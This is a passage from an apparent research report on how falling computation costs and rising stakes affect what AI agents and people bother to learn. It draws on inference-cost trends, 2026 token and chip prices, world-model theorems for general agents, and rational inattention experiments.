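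Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the top band of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the bottom band fell by a factor of 1.7. So the price of answering a question has fallen much faster if the question used to require the best model than if a small, old model could already answer it.

### The best performance available

Costs have risen for anyone who always uses the best model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but improving the score by one percent takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new best score costs ten times as much. On the science test, scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost constant.

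In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked for the same pattern in longer tasks. He used data from METR, an organization that measures how long a person would need to do the software tasks that AI systems can complete. Over seven years, that time grew from seconds to hours, while the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold and the size of the models 4,000-fold.

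Ord divided the cost of running a model on a task by the hours a human engineer would need for it. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for the engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability, where OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord cautions that the sample is small and that METR only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so their true cost could be several times lower.

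Ord has also argued that this expense will persist. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but someone has to pay for the longer reasoning every time a model does it. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

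Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given ability falls too quickly for the burden to last. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Because each of its tokens cost more, the total cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

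More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given task falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. The decline could slow, because a model may need some minimum size to be a capable agent, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be less reliable outside the tests. Epoch AI gives little weight to Ord's 10,000-fold estimate, which comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis.

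The two token counts are compatible. Ord's 100,000-fold increase comes from a period when tasks became much longer, and the drop from 43 million to 5 million is for one score on one test. Ord also expects the cost of a new ability to fall over time. The disagreement is over how much this helps people who keep moving on to harder tasks.

Whether an agent keeps ignoring something depends more on the cost of a fixed ability than on the rising costs that Ord describes. A question that was too expensive for an agent to examine last year costs less to examine now. The rising costs affect the agent's main task, and so how much of its budget remains for anything else.

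### The price and the rent of chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips.

The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, faster than performance per dollar, so buyers must be spending about 1.7 times as much each year. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Each unit of training computation has therefore become about 30 percent cheaper each year, and developers have put those savings and a great deal of additional money into larger training runs.

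Many companies rent their chips, and rents depend on scarcity as well as manufacturing costs. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index from the data company Silicon Data, in which the rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

Rents for AI chips rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes large groups of chips as hard to find for rent. In November, rents went up 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), which doesn't name the source of its figures.

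### Cheaper tokens in 2026

Token prices fell in the same year. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows the divergence with data from Silicon Data and from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. He attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, not to cheaper chips.

Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that by late October, Silicon Data's average price across many models had fallen 54 percent from its late May peak of $2.07 per million tokens. Ramp's index, based on what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48 percent from its February peak of $1.22. On November 11, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price had dropped 21 percent in the past month.

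The average price of tokens can fall without any price cuts. Suppose a company buys one million tokens from a model priced at $5 per million and one million from a model priced at 50 cents per million, for an average of $2.75 per million. If it then buys nine million from the cheaper model and still one million from the expensive one, the average drops to 95 cents.

In 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, according to Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026). Companies also began steering employees toward cheaper models that year. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September.

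Longer tasks also lowered the average price per token. An agent on a long job repeatedly sends the same text to the model, and providers charge much less for input they have already processed and cached. As cached input becomes a larger share of all tokens, the average falls even if new reasoning costs as much as before.

Despite its name, Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index measures the average price per token, not spending. In June, Fortune (2026) mistakenly cited it as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and quoted the economist Torsten Slok calling this "Jevons paradox in action." The average price had doubled, so the 54 percent fall after May took it back to roughly its level in late 2025.

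### Does cheaper computation lead to more spending?

When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, which offsets part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which total consumption goes up. William Stanley Jevons observed it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

When the price falls, total spending rises only if growth in usage more than offsets the drop. In November 2026, the average token price in the EconoTimes figures fell 39 percent, so usage had to grow 64 percent to keep spending level. Usage grew 79 percent, and spending rose 8 percent, after rising 40 percent in October.

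Growth was slower in Ramp's data. Phillips reports that business spending on tokens was flat in August and September while usage rose. Kharazian reports that in October, spending on OpenAI tokens grew 2.1 percent and spending on Anthropic tokens grew 0.5 percent. The rebound absorbed nearly all of the savings but raised spending very little.

The trend among the heaviest spenders is less clear. Kharazian told Phillips that they were slowing their spending the most, and the median for the top 1 percent of firms did fall 9.7 percent in August, to $7,205 per employee per month. But by October it was about $10,200. Ramp warns that this group is small and its figures are volatile.

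It is also hard to tell from these months how users respond to lower prices, because when customers start using a cheap model heavily, usage rises and the average price falls even if no seller has changed its prices. EconoTimes reported higher usage of two inexpensive Chinese models in November, which suggests that a shift toward cheap models accounts for some of the change.

In the stocking example, spending on information stayed nearly level after a price cut only when the list of products was very long and the stakes fell slowly from one product to the next. Flat spending in 2026 would fit a similarly long list of uses for AI that are almost worth paying for. But these uses are mostly tasks that companies want done. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Kharazian could classify by department. The data don't show how many side matters an agent would look into if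 tokens were cheaper.

Chips play the role that coal played in Jevons's argument, and the rebound appears stronger for chips. Chip rents rose in 2026 even though the industry was adding computing power at a rapidly growing rate, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Some of that demand came from training new models.

### Why cheap tokens can have a high shadow price

For an agent with a fixed allowance of computation, like the AI system with 100 hours a day, a side question competes with the main job however cheap tokens are on the market. If the allowance is a number of tokens, a price cut doesn't change this at all. If it is a sum of money, halving the price doubles the number of tokens the agent can use. How much that lowers the shadow price depends on how quickly extra tokens lose their value. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that test scores rise with the logarithm of inference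 computation until they approach the maximum. If the payoff from the agent's job follows the same pattern, it equals V × ln N plus a constant, where N is the number of tokens and V depends on how valuable the job is. One more token is then worth

V/N.

Doubling the number of tokens therefore halves the shadow price. If the job also becomes twice as valuable, the shadow price doesn't change, and the agent has no more reason than before to investigate the side question.

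Many companies limited their use of AI in 2026. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months and then capped employees' use of AI. When a cap like this prevents work that would be worth more than the computation for it costs, the shadow price of computation is higher than its market price.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, started charging for its Copilot coding assistant by usage. Under a flat subscription, an extra request costs nothing until the user reaches a limit. For some Copilot users, the price of extra computation therefore rose in the same year that token prices fell.

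### The measure that corresponds to λ

For an agent that gets its information by computing, λ depends on two things:

λ = (value of a token to the agent) × (tokens needed to remove one unit of uncertainty).

If an agent can buy as much computation as it likes, a token is worth its market price to that agent. The closest available measure of λ is then the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, because that cost reflects both the price of tokens and the number needed. This measure leaves out the cost of gathering new data.

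The same measure applies to an agent with a fixed dollar budget, as long as its main job stays the same and extra computation has logarithmic returns. An agent with a fixed amount of chip time benefits only from better algorithms. In both cases, λ falls more slowly if the agent's main job becomes more valuable.

| How the agent gets computation | Approximate yearly fall in λ, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
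| Buys freely at the market price | 5- to 10-fold |
| Fixed budget in dollars, same main job | 5- to 10-fold |
| Fixed amount of chip time, same main job | 3-fold |
| Fixed amount of chip time, main job triples in value each year | None |

The first two rows assume that the agent, or whoever runs it, always switches to the best-value model. Over the 19 months that Gundlach and colleagues studied, a yearly fall of 5- to 10-fold compounds to about 13- to 40-fold. In the stocking example, where losses shrink with the square of a product's rank, that would raise the number of products worth researching from 9 to between 35 and 60.

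The token indexes for 2026 don't extend this estimate, because they track a changing mix of models instead of a fixed level of performance. For an agent with a tight budget and increasingly valuable work, λ may have fallen much less than any published price.

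## Does greater competence require a more accurate model of the world?

Researchers have proved that, in simple environments, an agent that succeeds at enough long, multi-step goals must have an accurate world model. The model must be more accurate if the goals are longer or the agent succeeds more often. But even a highly competent agent can fail to model rare events or anything its goals don't depend on.

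Cheaper computation can therefore lead to a fuller world model in two ways. Even if an agent's tasks stay the same, a lower λ makes more matters worth examining. If people also respond to lower costs by giving agents longer and more varied tasks, agents will need to know more to succeed.

### Reading an agent's estimates from its choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an environment with a finite number of states and actions. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent's world model is its set of estimates of these probabilities.

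The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. Other goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. Goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent's chance of success can fall below that of the best possible agent, as a fraction of the latter. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it at least 60 percent of the time. The agent must meet this standard on every goal up to depth n.

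In the proof, the agent chooses between two ways to succeed. Suppose a warehouse robot's grip holds with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to find out whether the robot's behavior reflects that number. The robot must press a red or blue button and then try to grip ten boxes. It succeeds if it pressed red and at most k grips hold, or if it pressed blue and more than k hold. It can't influence whether a grip holds, so its only real decision is which button to press.

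| k | Chance that at most k hold | Chance that more than k hold | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/10. A robot with a δ of 0.5 may press the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer learns only that P is roughly between 0.6 and 0.8. With more tries, the share of grips that hold tends to be closer to P, which narrows the range. Each try adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21.

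For agents that don't randomize their choices, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate any transition probability in this way with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer uses only the agent's choices, so the information must be present in the agent's behavior. The proof doesn't establish that the agent consults such a model when it plans.

### Why rare events can stay unlearned

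The next table gives the largest error the formula allows for an agent with a failure rate close to zero.

| True probability P | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.004 |

At a depth of 101, the agent's implied estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound on the error is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. Under the formula, guaranteeing an estimate within 10 percent of the true value requires a depth of about 200 for the probability of 0.5 and about 19,800 for the probability of 0.01.

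The 19,800 figure comes from a bound that covers agents with any failure rate below 1. A perfect agent switches buttons at the median number of successes, which always differs from the average by at most one, so the resulting estimate is off by at most one divided by the number of tries. Estimating the rare event's probability to within 10 percent then takes 1,000 tries, or a depth of 2,001.

Even a perfect robot can ignore a rare event without doing worse when its goals are short. Suppose its grip holds only one time in a hundred and it makes 50 tries, which gives the goal a depth of 101. The chance that no grip holds is 61 percent, so red is the better button even when k is zero. A robot that believed its grip never held would also press red for every k. Its false belief first leads it to press the wrong button at 69 tries.

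Rare events matter more when a goal takes more steps, because small risks accumulate. If a machine has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step, it survives ten steps 90 percent of the time but a hundred steps only 37 percent. An agent that ignores breakdowns will choose this machine over a method that works 60 percent of the time. That choice is right for a ten-step job but wrong for a hundred-step one, so the agent needs to account for breakdowns only in the longer job, even though they are equally likely at each step in both.

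Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one at depths up to 1,001, its world model has the same guaranteed accuracy as that of a nearly perfect agent at depths up to 101. So AI systems that begin to complete very long tasks, even unreliably, may already need good models of the steps involved.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the method recovered the transition probabilities with an average error of 0.157 for the least trained agents and 0.034 for the most trained. The recovered models were fairly accurate even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy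 for any of them.

The agents in this experiment planned with explicit world models, which the recovery method had no access to. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent's existing world model can be recovered from its choices, not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is useless at a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method could give a useful one for agents whose goals must all come true at the next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If one grip holds 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, it should use the first, just as it should if the figures are 9 percent and 8 percent. Perfect choices therefore place no limit on how wrong the agent's probabilities can be.

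An agent whose goals take several steps must compare one series of uncertain steps with another, which it can't do with only a ranking of actions. So two agents with equally good records can need very different amounts of knowledge. A system that answers each request with a single action may know little about how likely its actions are to work, but one that manages a project over hundreds of steps must know a good deal about the steps it relies on.

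### Randomness and hidden states

Real agents often randomize, and they rarely see the complete state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomize, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that presses red or blue by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. At a depth of 101, with a failure rate near zero, the error in estimating a probability of one half can be as large as 0.11.

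The result for hidden states is stranger, since it covers even an agent that can't see anything. The goals have no deadline, so a blind agent can act at random until it has made all the required tries. Only its first choice requires knowledge, but to make that choice well, the agent must still know how likely the transition is.

Greater competence requires a more accurate model of the world only if the agent's goals concern the true state of the environment. If they concern what the agent observes, it can be optimal without an accurate model of the underlying world. For example, a delivery program that succeeds whenever customers report receiving their parcels needs to predict those reports, and needs to predict actual deliveries only to the extent that they affect the reports.

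### Competence in pieces

The theorem assumes that an agent's failure rate stays within the same bound on every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is impossible at unlimited depth for any imperfect agent that doesn't randomize and bases each action only on its goal and the current state. The proof takes a goal at which the agent does slightly worse than the best possible agent and requires the agent to achieve it repeatedly. If the agent is 95 percent as likely as the best agent to succeed each time, it is less than half as likely as the best agent to succeed 14 times in a row, and less than a tenth as likely to succeed 45 times in a row.

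Richens and colleagues' bound shrinks toward zero if n grows while δ stays fixed below 1. For the agents in Lu and colleagues' proof, δ can't stay fixed as n grows, so Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that these agents' world models must approach perfect accuracy. Lu and colleagues adopt the big world hypothesis, that the environment is far larger than any agent in it, and expect competence to be uneven.

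They therefore ask what an agent must know about one transition if it succeeds at goals that test that transition. Their goals also offer two alternatives, but each specifies an exact number of successes. With ten grips, the robot might have to choose between aiming for exactly six that hold and exactly seven. If P is 0.7, seven is likelier than six and also likelier than eight. A perfect robot's choices then place P between 7/11 and 8/11. For m tries, which make a goal of depth 2m + 1, the error is at most

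1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With 50 tries, an even chance and a failure rate near zero, the formula gives about 0.01, compared with 0.07 under the earlier bound from Richens and colleagues. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the figures are 0.043 and 0.075. The formula's second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows, so at the 10 percent failure rate the earlier bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 500.

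The new bound requires a failure rate below one half and applies only to transitions that pass a certification test. The test compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability or a good estimate of it, so the tester must already know that probability at least roughly. This is feasible in a simulator or with plenty of recorded data. The method is therefore suitable for checking an agent's knowledge of familiar transitions, but not for finding out how an unfamiliar environment works.

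An agent's success at some goals is weak evidence of what it knows about other transitions. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does poorly at a set of goals, an observer can construct a false world model in which the same behavior would be competent. The observer therefore can't tell from poor performance whether the agent misunderstands its environment or plans badly.

In a simulated maze of 625 cells, Lu and colleagues gave an agent two tasks. In the first, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent moved erratically and often got stuck in loops, although its performance on the first task gave no reason to expect this.

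For an agent in a large environment, greater competence requires an accurate model of the transitions its successful tasks depend on. If the agent takes on different tasks, the set of transitions it must model accurately changes too, and may grow or shrink.

### Wrong models that plan well

An agent may not need to know the probability of every outcome of a transition, even when its tasks depend on that transition. Suppose wind carries a delivery drone to one of three landing pads. The first job pays $10 for a parcel at the north pad, nothing at the middle pad and $5 at the south pad. The second pays $10 at the south pad and nothing elsewhere.

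| Model | North | Middle | South | Average pay, first job | Average pay, second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 30% | 20% | $6 | $2 |
| Wrong model A | 60% | 40% | 0% | $6 | $0 |
| Wrong model B | 20% | 0% | 80% | $6 | $8 |

If the drone only has to decide whether the first job is worth its costs, all three models lead to the same decision, as would infinitely many others. The second job rules out both wrong models in the table, and the two jobs together rule out every model except the true one. A third job that paid the sum of the first two would add no constraint.

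*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) generalizes this idea. Planning methods often evaluate an action by adding its immediate reward to the average value of the states it may lead to. Given a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a set of value functions (which assign a number to every state), two models are value equivalent if this calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions can shrink the set of models that are equivalent to the true one, but never enlarge it.

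With S states and A actions, m policies and k functions that are suitably independent of each other leave a set of models with at most

S × (SA − mk)

dimensions, meaning numbers that can vary freely. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete model has 1,900 free numbers. Five policies and ten functions leave at most 1,000. Five policies and twenty functions leave none, so only the true model remains. But with a single policy, as many as 1,600 can stay free no matter how many functions the model must get right, because that policy doesn't reveal the separate effects of every action.

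An agent with little capacity can benefit from this freedom. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained to give correct values with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. They limited the capacity of both kinds and tested them on moving between four rooms, playing a simple catching game and balancing a pole. The models trained for values generally led to better decisions, especially when capacity was most limited, because the other models used some of their capacity on details that didn't affect the plan. As capacity gets cheaper, an agent has less reason to leave out such details, though it still gains nothing from modeling them.

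*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that the set needn't shrink to the true model alone. The earlier result allowed any assignment of numbers to states, but if the agent's reward is fixed, the model only has to predict the value that each policy actually produces. Many wrong models can then remain even if the agent considers every possible policy, and all of them lead to optimal plans.

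Suppose each landing pad has a lamp that changes color, and no payment depends on the color. The drone will then make the same decisions whatever colors its model predicts. Considering more flight plans for the same jobs won't change that, but adding a job that pays extra for landing under a green lamp will.

The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem must be able to pursue goals about any state, including the color of a lamp, so their models can't leave out such details. An AI assistant that takes instructions from millions of people is closer to that case than a program that only plays chess. The range of goals an AI system must serve may therefore affect what it models as much as its skill at any one of them does.

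### More tasks, fewer representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a similar argument about neural networks' representations, the patterns of numbers that encode an input inside the network. It argues that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so networks that solve more tasks should become more alike and converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It also cites an earlier version of the idea, the contravariance principle, under which harder goals have fewer solutions.

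As with value equivalence, adding tasks can't increase the number of workable solutions, but several may remain. Agreement among networks also doesn't prove that they are accurate. Networks that learn from the same incomplete data can become similar partly because they have the same gaps.

Huh and colleagues found that the representations of more capable models were more alike, even when some models processed images and others text. For one measure, they took a set of items, such as pictures with captions, found each item's nearest neighbors in each model's representation, and counted how many neighbors the models shared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for this convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

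Some of the apparent convergence is an artifact of network size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common similarity measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

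To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the trend toward greater overall similarity largely disappeared. The same items were still neighbors across models, but the distances between them differed. Two maps could likewise show the same towns as closest to each other but place them different distances apart. Such similarity would be too weak to establish a shared, accurate model of the world.

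In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that applying the correction to the best match among many layers can remove a trend in overall similarity. They conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports less encouraging results for language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Similarity was concentrated in the stages that process the input, and was greatest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. On a scale where 1 means identical, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design. However, Gröger and colleagues found that this scale is sensitive to width, so the raw scores may exaggerate the similarity of both groups.

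*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would examine what representations do in tasks. The theorems about agents use this approach. Their evidence that a model is accurate is the agent's success at goals, so two agents wouldn't count as accurate just because they shared the same mistaken beliefs.

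Huh and colleagues suggest that energy limits might lead specialized systems to develop different representations. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that systems can converge on similar representations despite such limits if their tasks together cover the structure of the data, and that the limits may even help by removing unnecessary activity. On this view, convergence depends more on a broad range of tasks than on abundant computation.

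### Accuracy without a price

The theorems about agents assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities. Most also assume that the agent can see the full state. In a changing world, an agent's model can go out of date even if its goals and abilities stay the same, so the agent must keep learning to stay as accurate. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on real agents to be stricter than those in their simple environments. If an agent can't feasibly learn how its environment works, it has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks.

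The bounds give the accuracy that success requires but leave out the cost of getting it. An agent that pays for information may prefer to fail more often. Suppose it learns a probability by watching repeated trials. To get a typical error of 10 percent of the true value, it needs about 100 trials for an event with a probability of 0.5 and about 9,900 for one with a probability of 0.01. At a cent per trial, the trials cost $1 and $99. If the agent would lose only $50 by being wrong about the rarer event, it should accept the failures rather than pay for the trials.

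The goals in the proofs also allow unlimited time, so an agent that takes a million steps to succeed does as well as one that succeeds at once. Cifuentes notes that the result for hidden states might no longer hold if delay were penalized. With a deadline, the best available agent might use a rough model to decide quickly.

If each trial requires gripping a real box, cheaper computation barely reduces the $99 cost, just as it barely reduces the cost of the oil prospector's test well. The agent may then keep ignoring the rare event, however capable it is otherwise.

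## Do people and AI systems pay more attention when more is at stake?

People look more closely when more is at stake, but in laboratory tests their accuracy improves much less than predicted by the standard model, which assumes that getting information takes effort. On problems that call for an unfamiliar way of thinking, it may not improve at all. A medical image classifier also learned different things when researchers changed the stakes in its training, roughly as if learning took effort. Most of the evidence on language models is about how they respond to difficulty rather than stakes.

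These results also bear on cheaper computation, because raising the stakes while information stays equally hard to get should affect learning in the same way as making information easier to get. Experimenters can raise a reward much more easily than they can make thinking less effortful.

### Paying people to look at colored balls

In *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, Caplin and Dean (2013) showed people a screen with 100 red and blue balls. In the hard version, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability. In the easy version, either 47 or 53 were red. Participants could win $2, $10, $20 or $30 for a right answer, depending on the round, and faced each prize 50 times. The easy version had 41 participants and the hard version had 46.

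Accuracy rose with the prize, but more slowly than the per-bit model from the truck example predicts. In that model, the odds of being right grow exponentially with the stake, so someone whose odds are two to one for a $10 prize should reach four to one for $20 and eight to one for $30. Caplin and Dean fitted both the per-bit model and a more flexible formula for the cost of information to their data, and the flexible formula matched much better. Their estimates imply the following accuracies.

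| Version and prize | Per-bit model, best fit | Flexible model, best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, $2 | 56% | 76% |
| Easy, $30 | 97% | 85% |
| Hard, $2 | 52% | 61% |
| Hard, $30 | 79% | 75% |

In the flexible model, once accuracy is fairly high, halving the error rate requires a prize about 64 times as large. A 64-fold cut in the cost of information would have the same effect. This is an extrapolation, since the largest prize was only 15 times the smallest, but it suggests that many mistakes might remain even after a large fall in the cost of attention.

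One possible explanation is that people don't value $30 fifteen times as much as $2. Caplin and Dean estimated each participant's attitude to risk from choices between lotteries, and could run the comparison for 50 people. When prizes were counted at their dollar value, 34 percent of these people responded significantly less to a higher prize than the per-bit model predicts. After the adjustment for risk attitude, 26 percent still did, and 4 percent responded more than the model predicts.

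Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, avoided the problem by rewarding participants with points that raised their chance of winning a fixed $40 prize. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but very few did. As the reward for a correct answer rose from 5 points to 95, average accuracy among the 52 participants rose from 67 percent to 75 percent. The per-bit model, fitted to the accuracy at 5 points, would predict fewer than one mistake in 100,000 at 95 points.

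Averages can mislead here because participants differed widely. Some were close to guessing at every reward, some were nearly always right even for 5 points, and others became more accurate as the reward rose. But the same pattern appeared when Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the per-bit model predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster.

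The broader theory did better, with 81 percent of participants making choices consistent with some cost of information, whatever its formula. But this test is easy to pass, because it requires little more than that people make sensible use of what they have seen and don't become less accurate when the reward goes up.

### New options and strong beliefs

A new option can also make a fact worth learning. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 28 people chose between a guaranteed 50 points and a gamble that paid slightly less if 49 balls were red and slightly more if 51 were. In one version, the gamble paid 40 or 55 points. People had little reason to look closely, and when 51 balls were red, they took the gamble only 28 percent of the time.

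Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. When 51 balls were red, the new option was the worst of the three, yet people now took the original gamble 56 percent of the time. When 49 were red, they still hardly ever took the gamble. The new option probably made it worth finding out how many balls were red, and people who learned that 51 were could see that the gamble was best. If people's attention had been fixed, adding an option could not have caused an existing one to be chosen more often.

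New options that come with more computing power could affect an AI system in the same way that becoming able to repaint buses affected the commuter.

The theory also predicts that people will stop looking when they are confident enough. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 people by making one answer more likely in advance. For instance, someone who is right 70 percent of the time when the odds are even should stop looking once they know that one answer has a 75 percent chance of being correct, and give that answer every time.

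Depending on the odds, 27 to 35 percent of the people who should have stopped looking gave the more likely answer every time. Among those who should have kept looking, the figure was 0 to 13 percent. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who should have stopped didn't. Real attention thresholds seem to be less sharp than the theory's.

### A month's income for the right answer

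Enke, Gneezy and colleagues raised the stakes much further in *Cognitive Biases*. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, and offered a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

Students offered the larger bonus spent 39 percent more time on the problems. Their accuracy clearly improved on only one type of problem, where a tempting first answer is wrong but easy to check. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. The larger bonus raised the share of correct answers on such questions from 38 percent to 48 percent.

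Accuracy on the other problems didn't improve significantly. One was to estimate the probability that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram. If, for example, 1 percent of women have the disease, and the test detects 80 percent of cases but gives a false positive for 9.6 percent of healthy women, the answer is about 8 percent, because most positive results come from the much larger group of healthy women. Only 11 percent of responses to problems in this form were roughly correct, and the data rule out an improvement of more than 4 percentage points from the larger bonus.

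Rewording a problem improved students' answers far more than raising the bonus did. In one task, students saw four cards reading "3", "8", "Green" and "Brown", and had to decide which ones to turn over to test the claim that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Only 14 percent correctly chose "8" and "Brown". In a task with the same logic, the goal was to find underage drinkers in a bar, and the cards read "Drinking Beer", "Drinking Soda", "16 years old" and "25 years old". This time 57 percent correctly chose "Drinking Beer" and "16 years old". A hundredfold increase in the bonus made no significant difference to performance on either task.

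Enke and colleagues conclude that people often make these errors because they lack "the right way of looking at the problem", which they can't easily find by trying harder. They also argue that the results cast doubt on rational inattention as an explanation of such biases. The students' reported confidence hardly changed with the bonus, so they may have believed their answers were already right, or that further effort wouldn't help.

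Everyone knows how to count, so participants in the colored balls task can get a more accurate answer by spending more time. But many people don't know how to combine a test result with the frequency of a disease, so spending more time on the mammogram problem may only lead them to repeat the same mistake. Raising the stakes or making thinking easier should therefore help most when an agent already has a method that works.

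### Inflation becomes worth noticing

Outside the laboratory, how much a fact matters can change without anyone planning it. When prices rise by 2 percent a year, a household loses little by not knowing the inflation rate. When they rise by 8 percent, not knowing it can lead to bad decisions about wages and savings.

In *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025) measured attention to inflation by telling randomly chosen people a published figure, such as the latest inflation rate. The less people's forecasts changed after they heard the figure, the more likely it was that they already knew it.

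In 2018, when US inflation was close to 2 percent, households that were told the latest rate based their new forecasts roughly three quarters on that figure and one quarter on their earlier beliefs. By late 2021 and early 2022, when inflation was much higher, these weights had reversed. Telling households the central bank's inflation target also had less effect than before, but the change was smaller. People had apparently already learned a good deal about recent price rises and less about monetary policy.

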